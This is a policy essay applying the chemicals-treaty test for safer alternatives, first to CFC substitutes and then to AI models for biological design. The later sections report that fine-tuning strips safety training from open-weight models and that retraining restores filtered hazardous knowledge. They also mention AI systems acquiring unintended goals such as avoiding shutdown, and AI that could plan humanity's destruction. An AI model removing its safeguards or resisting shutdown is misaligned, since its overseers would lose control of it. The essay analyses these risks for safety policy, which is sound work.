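The other response is to compare each alternative on many hazards at once: ozone depletion, warming, toxicity, persistence, flammability and breakdown products. For refrigerants, this would have shown decision-makers from the start that HFCs cause warming. It would also show that 2-BTP damages ozone less than halon 1301, a difference the PFAS definition obscures by covering only 2-BTP.

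This approach needs data on every candidate and a way to weigh unlike harms. Inhaler makers already face this problem. They can replace HFC-134a with HFC-152a, which has about a tenth of its carbon footprint and is not a PFAS, or with HFO-1234ze(E), which hardly warms the climate but could fall under the PFAS ban. No calculation determines how much warming is worth how much persistent pollution. A medicine may also perform well with only one of the two, and developing a new inhaler takes eight to ten years. The comparison can only include harms that someone has thought to look for, so in 1930 it would have missed the damage CFC-12 does to the ozone layer.

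The US Environmental Protection Agency has combined parts of both responses. It sorted about 2,500 PFAS into groups by chemical make-up and requires toxicity tests on representatives of the groups for which it has no data. This costs less than testing every substance, though a representative's toxicity may differ from that of the rest of its group. The EU could similarly use the class to decide which substances need a derogation, then compare many hazards to decide which uses get one. For aircraft, officials would have to compare the blend with halon, which airlines would otherwise continue to install.

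### Were HFCs a mistake?

The first argument for HFCs is that the ozone problem was urgent. Users needed replacements that worked in familiar equipment and were neither flammable nor toxic. HFC-134a met those requirements and has 87% less warming potential than CFC-12. Judged by overall risk, replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a was an improvement, even for the climate. Waiting for HFOs would have kept CFCs or HCFCs in many products for about two more decades.

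Critics can reply that the parties knew about the warming and had other options for some uses. By 1993, German shops were selling household refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. The Panel reports an estimate that developing countries have replaced about 80% of one major HCFC in foam with fluorocarbon-free alternatives. Much of that change came later, with better equipment and international funding, so it is weaker evidence about what was possible in the early 1990s. The replacement of HCFC-22 with R-410A is also harder to defend, because it reduced ozone depletion only a little and increased warming per tonne.

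HFCs were a reasonable first replacement where nothing else was safe and ready, but governments should have set an end date for them, as they had for HCFCs. Companies built factories and products around HFCs for about 25 years before the Kigali Amendment, and some now have to convert a second time. Almost 100 manufacturers of pressurised inhalers must now change propellants, and many of them had already switched from CFCs to HFCs. The Panel warns that smaller producers in poorer countries may not manage the change without larger partners.

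## Whether controls must wait for alternatives

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, no company sold HFC-134a for use in refrigerators and car air conditioners, where it later replaced CFC-12. Within a decade, CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80%. Few people doubt that substitutes made this possible, but there is disagreement about whether they came before the treaty or because of it.

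The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had "already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives" and that an agreement largely suited them. This would suggest that governments should ban a substance once something can replace it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote by contrast that the Montreal Protocol was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". If he was right, a government that waits for an alternative may remove the main reason to develop one. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) quotes both claims and tests them.

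### What DuPont knew before the treaty

DuPont made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States in 1986. It began looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s, after two chemists argued that CFCs could destroy ozone. In a position statement of September 1986, DuPont summarised its findings, published in 1980, that several compounds met its environmental safety criteria and had suitable physical properties for some but not all uses of CFCs.

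Companies could meet the first controls without any of these compounds. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols, then their largest use, and companies switched to products such as pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. Aerosols are the best example for Sunstein's side, because a cheap alternative existed and the ban was easy to meet.

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and solvents. In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50%. Both studies drew on surveys and interviews with industry. People who wanted larger cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the studies, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*.

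In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to freeze the other uses of CFCs, but industry blocked the plan. Manufacturers stopped their research on substitutes around 1981. Dugoua, drawing on Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), explains that they did so because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, dates the suspension to the start of the Reagan administration, which opposed new regulation.

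DuPont gave a similar explanation in 1986, saying that neither the market nor regulation had given companies the incentive to sell the substitutes or change the equipment. With that incentive, it believed, alternatives could be on sale in volume in "roughly five years". Companies would need that time to test for toxicity, build factories and adapt equipment.

This is valuable evidence because DuPont wrote it a year before the treaty, before anyone could have shaped the account to fit the outcome. But the company also had reasons to choose its words carefully. It still saw no immediate danger from CFCs at current levels, and it was asking for a worldwide limit on emissions, far short of a ban. A five-year estimate gave it an argument against faster action.

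In 1987 companies were already making at least two of the main candidates to replace CFCs, HCFC-22 in large quantities and HCFC-142b in small ones. DuPont thought HCFC-22 could replace CFC-12 in more cooling equipment if manufacturers redesigned the machines. Dugoua is less optimistic and says HCFC-22's toxicity severely limited its use outside foams. Users could also recycle CFCs and waste less of them. These measures made the first cuts fairly cheap, but a complete phase-out would depend partly on molecules that companies had no commercial experience with.

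Chemists had known about many of these molecules for decades, which helps explain the disagreement. Under the Stockholm Convention's definitions, substitutes for many uses were technically feasible by 1980, because experts could foresee how to apply them. But most were not available in 1987, because nobody could buy them in quantity or use them in existing machines.

### The race after 1987

The Protocol required developed countries to freeze their CFC production and consumption and then halve both by 1998. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and threatened to ban trade in products made with them, so a company could not count on escaping the rules by moving abroad.

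In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production, after nearly two decades of what INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) calls "tergiversation". Frieherr's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described CFC research as "a very hot race" set off by the treaty and DuPont's decision. DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents for HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. The company introduced its first HFC products in 1991 and was making eight blends by the end of 1994. Its 1986 estimate of five years was about right for the first products, but the full range took longer.

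Besides the treaty, new scientific findings put pressure on the company. Scientists had reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and they attributed it to CFCs in the same month as DuPont's announcement. A change of leadership is a less likely explanation, because Smith (1998) found in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* that management stayed consistent through the first three phases of the company's strategy.

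Governments also began to get better information about alternatives. Late in 1988 they set up the technology panel that became today's Panel. Each working group covered one field, such as refrigerants or solvents, and most members came from companies that used CFCs. These companies now faced a 50% cut and needed help to meet it. The Panel often found that reductions could go further and faster than people had believed, and its judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious.

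The parties tightened the schedule in 1990 and again in 1992:

| Year | Estimate or decision | Cut in CFCs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Rand's limit for the United States | 25% | None |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences committee's limit for the United States | 50% | None |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | 50% | 1998 |
| 1990 | London meeting | 100% | 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen meeting | 100% | 1996 |

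The treaty's cuts applied to developed countries and used 1986 as the baseline, so they are not strictly comparable with the 1979 estimates. Still, in 13 years governments had moved from a supposed limit of 25% or 50% to a complete ban with exemptions. The Panel had finished its first assessment by the London meeting. Its advice strongly influenced the parties, although they did not always follow it exactly.

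The Panel's work also made alternatives easier to adopt. Members from different companies solved problems together, then persuaded others in their industries to use the results. In some later assessments, members believed they could block further controls, and according to an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they made little serious effort to take part and produced weak reports. The article recommends the Panel as a model for climate policy, so it may overstate the Panel's influence. But its explanation is plausible, because a company that expects no ban has little reason to help officials find out whether it could manage without its product.

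### Counting patents and papers

Dugoua tested whether the treaty increased research by counting documents that mentioned any of 14 CFC substitutes. Twelve came from a scientific review of December 1988 and two from histories of the treaty. She searched American patents from 1976 onwards and scientific articles from 1970 onwards, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. (Dugoua (2025) published a later version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. The figures here come from the working paper.)

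A simple increase after 1987 could have reflected a general growth in chemical research. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have many industrial uses but no connection with ozone. From this group she chose the 28 chemicals whose earlier trends were closest to those of the substitutes. Her main estimate, known as difference-in-differences, is:

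**Effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (H₁ − H₀)**

S is the average number of documents per year that mention a substitute, and H is the same average for a comparison chemical. The subscript 0 means the years up to 1987, and 1 means the years after.

Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400%. Articles mentioning the substitutes increased by more than 500%. The effect became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

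This method counts a patent that lists five substitutes five times. Dugoua's second method counts it once and compares the 14 substitutes as a group with a weighted average of other chemicals that had followed a similar path before the treaty. The second method gives increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. These smaller figures are probably the better guide, and they still mean that research more than doubled.

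Dugoua also considered whether companies had developed substitutes earlier and kept them secret. If they had, we would expect a rush of patents once the treaty created a market. Instead, monthly patent counts rose gradually, and 87% of the companies that filed patents on substitutes after 1987 had not done so before. However, within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, another large chemical company, filed some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so these two companies probably had a head start on some technologies.

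Consumer boycotts are another possible explanation, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. Dugoua identified six substitutes whose uses, such as industrial cleaning, are not visible to consumers, and found that patents rose sharply for almost all of them too. Companies may still have responded to the new science because they expected national bans, with or without a treaty.

The study has other limits:

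- **It combines several causes.** The estimate includes the 1987 treaty, its ratification, the stricter schedules of 1990 and 1992, and the national laws that put them into effect. It cannot isolate the effect of the first agreement.
- **The list benefits from hindsight.** Most of the 14 substitutes came from a review written after the treaty, by which time researchers had decided which chemicals looked promising. This may exaggerate the increase.
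- **Patents are not products.** A patent may mention a chemical only in passing, and many patented inventions never reach the market. The count also leaves out alternatives such as recycling and cleaning with water.

Despite these problems, the study makes it hard to argue that industry had finished the work by 1987. It is stronger evidence that ozone controls as a whole increased research than that the original treaty did so alone.

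### Was the treaty cheap to sign?

The economist Scott Barrett offers a more careful version of the opposing view, which does not depend on substitutes having been on sale. In his 1994 model, each country pays for its own pollution cuts but all countries share the benefit, so each is tempted to let others pay. Large agreements hold together only when cuts are cheap, and countries would then make most of those cuts without an agreement. The treaty could therefore have succeeded because costs were favourable, while having little effect of its own.

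American interests fit this account. A 1987 analysis by the Environmental Protection Agency found that the benefits of controls, mostly fewer cancers, far exceeded the costs to industry. The first target was also modest, since negotiators had failed to agree on a full ban. *Contrasting Approaches* (Benedick, 1999) calls people who saw the treaty as an easy victory "revisionists". Benedick was the treaty's chief American negotiator, so he had an obvious interest in the question. In his account, the outcome remained uncertain until the last minute, and President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration to approve the treaty.

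Dugoua accepts that the first cuts were relatively cheap but argues that they made later ones cheaper. Suppose a country values each kilogram of CFCs it removes at $4. Removing the first half of its CFCs costs $2 per kilogram, and removing the rest costs $10. The country will agree to a 50% cut but reject a full ban. If that cut leads companies to develop substitutes that reduce the $10 cost to $3, the country will accept a full ban at a later meeting.

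By Barrett's reasoning, however, the country would have made the $2 cuts without a treaty, so any innovation they led to would have happened anyway. Cheap cuts also do not always lead to innovation. The American aerosol ban removed a very large use of CFCs, but the number of patents on substitutes for the other uses stayed low for nearly a decade, because switching to pump sprays did not help manufacturers make refrigerators without CFCs.

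The important difference in 1987 was probably in what companies expected. The Protocol covered the difficult uses, included trade restrictions and provided for regular reviews that could tighten the schedule. A refrigerator manufacturer could see that its supply of CFCs was at risk. Barrett himself later argued that the trade restrictions solved the enforcement problem, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

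### Choosing between "available now" and "available by a date"

A government could require that an alternative be available before it imposes any control. This protects users from losing something they need, but it rewards companies that do not look for alternatives. Manufacturers stopped their research into CFC substitutes around 1981, which helped keep substitutes off the market. Under a strict "available now" test, the lack of substitutes would have counted in favour of continuing to use CFCs.

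The other option is to ask whether an alternative could be available by a future date, but this risks a ban that nobody can comply with. Airlines, for instance, still cannot replace halon 1301 in aircraft cargo holds. The success with CFCs may also not be typical, since people study the Montreal Protocol largely because it worked.

Setting a date is much safer when the remaining work consists of known steps on a known candidate than when it depends on a discovery. In 1986 DuPont had candidate compounds and could list the remaining steps, most of them familiar work for a chemical company. For cargo holds, experts know of only one candidate, and if it fails, researchers will have to find another.

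Governments relied on future technology when they set the CFC dates, but they gave industry more time than its largest producer had said it needed, which made the dates less daring. The producer's estimate was five years, or 1992 if counted from the signing of the treaty. The first schedule allowed until 1998 for a 50% cut, and even the strictest deadline, the start of 1996, was more than eight years after the signing.

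The Protocol uses both tests, but at different times. The parties set a phase-out date based on what they expect to become possible. When that date arrives, a user who still has no alternative can seek an exemption based on what is available then.

This arrangement limits the damage from a wrong forecast. If the date is too early, exemptions allow necessary uses to continue, as they did for inhalers while companies reformulated them. If the date is too late, the parties can bring it forward. They can do this for a substance the treaty already controls through an "adjustment", which binds every party without new ratification. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties have made six sets of adjustments, including one in 2007 that sped up the phase-out of HCFCs.

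Exemptions can weaken a ban's deadline, because a manufacturer that is confident of receiving one may do no more research than if there were no ban. Putting an expiry date on the exemption helps only if renewal is uncertain and the applicant has to show what it has done in the meantime to find an alternative. The exemptions for inhalers and methyl bromide had these conditions and still lasted for many years, so the conditions reduce the incentive not to look for alternatives but don't remove it.

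### Companies that sell the replacement

In 1986, CFCs accounted for only 2.2% of DuPont's revenue and 0.9% of its staff, so the company could survive losing them. According to Smith, the CFC patents expired in the 1940s, so other companies could make the same gases. A ban would create demand for new products that DuPont could patent and sell at a higher price.

The interests of DuPont and the other leading producers changed as control became more likely. DuPont had spent years arguing for delay, and in the 1970s it started a programme of academic research into the ozone question through an industry association (Maxwell 1997, *The CFC Ban and DuPont's Regulatory Strategy*). *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) finds that the leading producers opposed an international agreement, later supported one and then raced to win the market for substitutes.

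Such companies can improve a judgement about alternatives. They have the laboratories and the customers, and the companies with the most CFC patents also filed the most patents on substitutes. A producer that expects to profit from a replacement has a reason to contradict users who say nothing else will work. It may also support a worldwide rule, because a ban in one country alone would leave its foreign competitors selling the cheaper product.

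The same interest can distort the judgement. Until a control is likely, a producer has reason to describe substitutes as expensive and far from ready. Once it is, the producer may exaggerate how ready its own product is, or play down its hazards. It also gains little from alternatives it cannot sell, such as recycling, a change of process or an unpatented gas. Producers searched mainly among close chemical relatives of CFCs, which suited existing equipment and their own factories. Some turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases that governments later had to control as well.

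The technology panel at first excluded experts from CFC producers, because negotiators distrusted these companies for their long history of obstruction. It admitted them in 1990, after its first assessment. By then its working groups included people with opposing interests. Makers of substitutes wanted a fast transition, users would bear the cost of moving too fast, and supporters of rival technologies knew enough to challenge each other's claims.

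That balance is harder to achieve when a judgement would decide one company's fortunes. *Issues in Science and Technology* reports that members tended to withhold what they knew in such cases. Balance is also difficult when one or two producers employ most of the experts. Even then, an authority can ask the producer for a list of the remaining steps and how long they will take, like the one DuPont gave in 1986, and have users and competitors check it.

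## Narrower AI models and non-AI methods as alternatives

No treaty applies the alternatives criterion to AI, so the rest of this section describes how a test that governments wrote for gases, pesticides and pigments might work there. Biological design is a good example because researchers have already built models that leave out hazardous knowledge and measured which capabilities those models lose.

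AI models help biologists predict a protein's shape, judge whether a mutation will damage the protein, and propose new proteins. The same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on hazardous knowledge in language models, points out that the facts used to develop vaccines also make biological threats easier to create.

### What would be replaced?

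Under chemicals law, regulators start with a named substance and examine what it does in each use. Negotiators of an AI treaty would first have to decide whether to replace a capability, a model or a task, and the possible alternatives differ in each case.

| What the treaty sets out to replace | Example from biology | Possible alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| A capability | Predicting how mutations change a viral protein | Less accurate prediction, or the same prediction for fewer users |
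| A model | A protein model trained on all known families, including viruses | A similar model trained without viral proteins |
| A task | Finding an antibody that blocks a particular virus | A filtered model, laboratory screening, conventional modelling or a team of experts |

If the treaty defines what must be replaced as a capability, almost nothing qualifies as a safer alternative, because any system that predicts viral mutations equally well has the same capability. If it names a model, more alternatives qualify, but a developer could evade the control by releasing a near copy under another name, much as manufacturers moved from short-chain to medium-chain chlorinated paraffins. Most alternatives qualify if the treaty names a task, such as finding antibodies, but the task describes the hazard poorly because most people who do it are no danger to anyone.

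A treaty could define dangerous AI by its capabilities and assess alternatives separately for each task. This would follow the Stockholm Convention, under which a chemical's hazard is established before possible replacements are assessed for each use. Tasks should be described by the result needed rather than the method, as in functional substitution for chemicals. For example, an official could compare a model with a laboratory on the task "find an antibody that blocks this virus in laboratory tests within six months", but not on "predict binding with a large protein model", which already requires a model.

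### Language models trained without hazardous text

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers usually add safeguards afterwards, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by trying to suppress dangerous knowledge. These safeguards are fragile in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, have usually been enough to undo them.

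O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the model from learning the hazardous material in the first place. They filtered the documents in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms associated with hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training collection passed without further review.
2. A small AI classifier read the documents that contained at least two of the terms and judged whether they were really about the hazardous subject.

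The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rated each answer separately. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

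The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subject, outperforming models with other safeguards by more than a factor of ten. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid "circuit breaking", a leading method for suppressing knowledge after training, but had no such effect on filtering.

The protection has a large gap, because the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one. Circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. The models were small and less capable than others of their size. Answering questions about biology is also much easier than carrying out an attack.

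Whether a filtered model counts as an alternative depends on who needs it. A lawyer or a schoolteacher would probably not notice the difference, but a vaccine researcher might lose the knowledge that made the model worth using. O'Brien and colleagues checked textbook biology separately but left virology out of that comparison because it overlaps with the hazardous material. This was reasonable for measuring side effects, but it leaves little evidence about whether a virologist could work with the filtered model.

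#### Work since *Deep Ignorance*

Later researchers have tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training, which reduces a model's errors, with steps that increased its errors on the unwanted subject, in this case medical text. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining on medical text as a filtered model did to match one trained on everything. This resistance to retraining could also be a drawback, since few hospitals would want a model that is hard to train on medicine.

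*Mark, Don't Erase* instead proposes leaving the hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a special marker before them, so that the model keeps the knowledge and learns what to refuse. This suits the virologist better. But safety then depends on the refusals, and users of open-weight models have repeatedly trained refusals away. Marking therefore seems better suited to a model that stays on its developer's computers.

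Another technique confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so the developer can remove that part before release. A single training run can therefore produce one model with the knowledge and one without. Most users could have the safer model, while a vetted laboratory used the other.

### Protein models trained without viruses

Developers of some specialised biological models already leave viral data out of training. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. These models are available now, so their value as alternatives depends on how well they perform and how much safer they are.

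In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering on the ESM-2 design, which learns by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and compared versions of the same size.

One test was to rank mutations by their effect on a protein. The researchers compared each ranking with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. At the largest size, removing viral proteins reduced the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements but left the average for 186 non-viral sets almost unchanged.

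The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 on viral proteins and the filtered ones gained 0.071, about 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. A chemist designing an enzyme for washing powder would therefore lose almost nothing by using the filtered model.

Some medical researchers would lose a good deal. The clearest loss was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. A narrower filter could protect some of this research, because removing particular virus families had little effect on predictions for the others.

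Retraining the models on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance at modest cost, although larger models cost more to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that governments may also need to control access to the models or the data.

This is less encouraging than *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two groups make different assumptions about data. O'Brien and colleagues expect good retraining material to be hard to get, since the documents and questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce. But most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. Data filtering may therefore protect a language model for longer than a protein model.

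A safety assessment should cover both the model a developer releases and what users can turn it into. Chemicals raise a similar problem. The refrigerant HFO-1234yf, for example, breaks down into an acid that persists in the environment. An open-weight model is harder to correct than a refrigerant because its developer cannot recall the copies.

It is also unclear how much danger the filter removes, even before anyone retrains the model. Maiwald and colleagues measured predictions about viral proteins and note that no benchmark yet converts scores on such predictions into biological risk. They trained only one model for each combination of model size and training data, and ESM-2 was relatively weak on viruses to begin with. Their results show that filtering can remove a capability selectively, but not that a filtered model would stop an attack.

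### Systems that predict but do not act

Filtering limits what a model knows, whereas Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would limit what a system does with its knowledge. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own. They are concerned that current training methods can give AI systems goals that nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown.

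The design has three stages. In the first, software sorts the training material into facts and claims. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company has declared its product safe, for example, the system records that the company said so and treats the product's safety as an open question. This should keep the system from adopting the opinions and aims of the people whose text it learns from.

In the second stage, developers train a predictor to estimate probabilities from this evidence. They never reward a prediction for its effects in the world, so training does not directly reinforce steering events.

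The third stage is a guardrail that checks each answer before release. It uses the predictor to compare the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent:

**Excess risk = ln[p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]**

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of harm if the system answers, and p₀ is the probability if it does not. If answering raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the excess risk is about 2.3. A guardrail with a limit of 2 would withhold the answer, and one with a limit of 3 would release it. Someone has to choose the limit, just as someone has to decide how much performance an alternative may lose.

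Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. For harmful answers to pass the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among possible predictors and that training does not favour them.

This evidence is a mathematical argument for a proposal, unlike the filtering experiments. The paper lists requirements for the first stage but does not give a finished algorithm. Under the Stockholm Convention's definitions, Scientist AI might eventually count as technically feasible, but it does not currently count as available.

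The Scientist AI proposal also excludes deliberate misuse by people, and even an honest prediction about a virus can be dangerous if someone misuses it. Scientist AI might replace an autonomous research agent that pursues its own goals, but it would do little about the risk that a person uses a biological model to cause harm.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI both as an alternative to general-purpose agents and as a guardrail for them. The second use would not be substitution, because the agent would still be there. The guardrail would resemble the plastic film that strawberry growers lay over fumigated soil, which reduces emissions of methyl bromide but does not replace it.

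#### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. His alternative is tool AI, which would not combine all three. A tool could be highly intelligent in one field, or broadly useful but dependent on people to decide and act.

Tool-like AI already exists. Aguirre describes the AI assistants of recent years this way, but says they were tool-like mainly because they were not competent enough to handle complex actions alone. Companies have since turned to autonomous agents. Unlike CFC substitutes, which became easier to buy as the technology improved, tool AI could become harder to find unless developers deliberately keep making it.

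Whether a tool can replace an agent also depends on how the agent's function is defined. Aguirre argues that companies want general autonomous AI because it could replace workers outright, while other AI can make workers more productive. A tool may be an adequate alternative if the function is to produce more with the same staff. If the function is to operate without staff, no tool qualifies, because a tool needs someone to use it. An official who accepted that second definition would rule out tools before assessing any alternatives.

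The idea adds little for biological design. A protein model is already a tool by Aguirre's standard because it is narrow and takes no action on its own, but people can still misuse it.

### Methods that use no AI

The Stockholm Convention's guidance counts pest control without chemicals as an alternative to a pesticide. By the same reasoning, a non-AI biological method could be an alternative to an AI model. Biologists designed proteins and vaccines long before such models existed.

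*Laboratory screening* means making many variants of a protein, testing them and keeping the best. In directed evolution, for which Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, scientists repeat this cycle over several generations. They need a quick test for the property they want, but they do not need to know why a variant works.

The number of variants is the main limit on laboratory testing. A protein with 100 amino acids, each of which could change to any of 19 others, has 1,900 variants with one change, about 1.8 million with two and about 1.1 billion with three. A laboratory can test all the variants with one change and perhaps many of those with two. A model is most useful for choosing which of the rest to test.

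*Conventional modelling* calculates how a protein's atoms attract and repel one another. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory used this approach to design Top7, a protein with a shape not previously seen in nature. Researchers can compare it fairly with AI at predicting the shapes of existing proteins, because they hold regular contests that use unpublished structures. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of the other entrants, and many of its predictions were close to laboratory accuracy. Conventional modelling would therefore be a clear step down for predicting the shapes of existing proteins.

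*Expert teams* use published research and experience to decide which proteins are worth testing. They are slow to assemble and expensive, but they can notice when a project has the wrong research question. AI projects also need these experts, because someone has to test the model's output.

Laboratory work is also the standard for judging the models. Maiwald and colleagues scored their models by comparing the predictions with measurements of real protein variants. The models' advantage is in predicting results for variants nobody has made, since a prediction only approximates the measurement for a variant that a laboratory has already tested.

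A fair comparison would therefore cover the whole task, including the laboratory tests that follow a prediction. Suppose a team with a model finds a working antibody after testing 200 candidates, while a team without one has to test 2,000. At €50 a test and 500 tests a week, the first team spends €10,000 over less than three days, and the second spends €100,000 over four weeks. The delay hardly matters if clinical trials then last five years, but it might in a fast-moving epidemic. These figures are invented, but an official would need real ones of this kind, which a model's benchmark score does not provide.

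Non-AI methods can also be dangerous. A laboratory can breed a more dangerous virus without any software. The argument for them is that they require skill, equipment and usually colleagues, who might notice what someone is doing. But these requirements also exclude honest scientists without a well-equipped laboratory, particularly in poorer countries. Under Annex F of the Stockholm Convention, that would count against the alternative's accessibility.

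### A proposed halt that keeps existing AI

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, separates safe from dangerous AI differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop progress towards AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, while keeping the AI applications that people already use.

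The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A run of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and a smaller one would need no permission. (The commentary on the draft contradicts the article by saying that runs in the middle band need only be reported.) Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ operations.

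The authors would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. They chose computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The effect on biology follows from a common rule of thumb:

**Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

| Model | Approximate operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Largest protein model trained by Maiwald and colleagues | 6 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
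| Language models trained by O'Brien and colleagues | 2 × 10²² | Inspectors must approve |
| DeepSeek-V3, a leading language model of its time | 3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The controls would not cover the protein model, whether or not its developer had removed the viruses. This doesn't undermine the draft's main purpose, since a protein model is not going to become a superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues also suggest that a halt would help against misuse, and their thresholds would do little to prevent misuse of specialised biological models.

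Three other provisions protect useful AI. Companies could keep running existing services on monitored chips. Research on specific applications, including drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would be "permitted and encouraged" as long as it did not advance general abilities. A technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

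None of these provisions depends on whether an alternative exists. A user gets an exemption under the Montreal Protocol by showing that a use is essential and has no adequate substitute, whereas a developer would get one under this draft by showing that the training run is safe. A hospital could not obtain a prohibited model on the ground that it needed the model and had no alternative. The prohibition would last until superintelligence could be made safely, regardless of how good the substitutes were in the meantime.

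The draft still depends on a modest claim about alternatives, that existing models and narrow research would preserve enough of AI's benefits to make the halt politically bearable. It doesn't claim that these would match a superintelligence. Some hoped-for benefits, such as cures for many diseases, might arrive later, so the main loss in performance would be speed. Aguirre asks whether getting such cures sooner is worth the risk.

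The claim also depends on existing models being safe enough to keep. In August 2025, the authors judged that the models then in use did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They warned that if a dangerous model had already been trained, controls would also have to cover running models. Governments considering the draft would need to reassess the models in use when they signed.

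### Can anything safer match a general capability?

One objection would make the whole exercise pointless. It has four premises:

1. An alternative must serve the same function acceptably well.
2. A general capability has no single function, so nothing narrower can serve all its functions.
3. What makes the capability useful also makes it dangerous.
4. Anything equally useful would therefore be equally dangerous.

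If all four are true, a dangerous general capability never has a safer alternative, so a treaty that exempted every use without one would exempt all uses of that capability.

The first premise is the definition that chemicals law uses. The second is true, but it matters less than it seems because regulators can judge each use separately, as they would for formaldehyde. A hospital might use a general model to summarise records, translate leaflets and study viral proteins. Only the protein work needs the dangerous capability, so a filtered model could replace the general one for the other two uses.

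This reply becomes harder to apply as the number of uses grows. In the chromium trioxide case, the European Commission warned that separate assessments could number in the millions, and people find new uses for a general model much faster than for a metal coating. Officials could group similar uses, as the Commission later allowed applicants to do, but they could not group uses that nobody has thought of yet, and losing those would hurt research.

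Officials who look at one use at a time also miss the value of generality. Suppose a clinic pays €2,000 a year for a general model that does 20 jobs, and a safer tool for each job costs €1,000. Each tool looks affordable, but all 20 would cost €20,000. An assessment of economic feasibility would have to consider the clinic's uses together.

The filtering experiments are evidence against the third premise as a general rule, because they show that much of what makes these models useful can be separated from what makes them dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge with no apparent loss of performance outside biology, and Maiwald and colleagues preserved nearly all performance on non-viral proteins.

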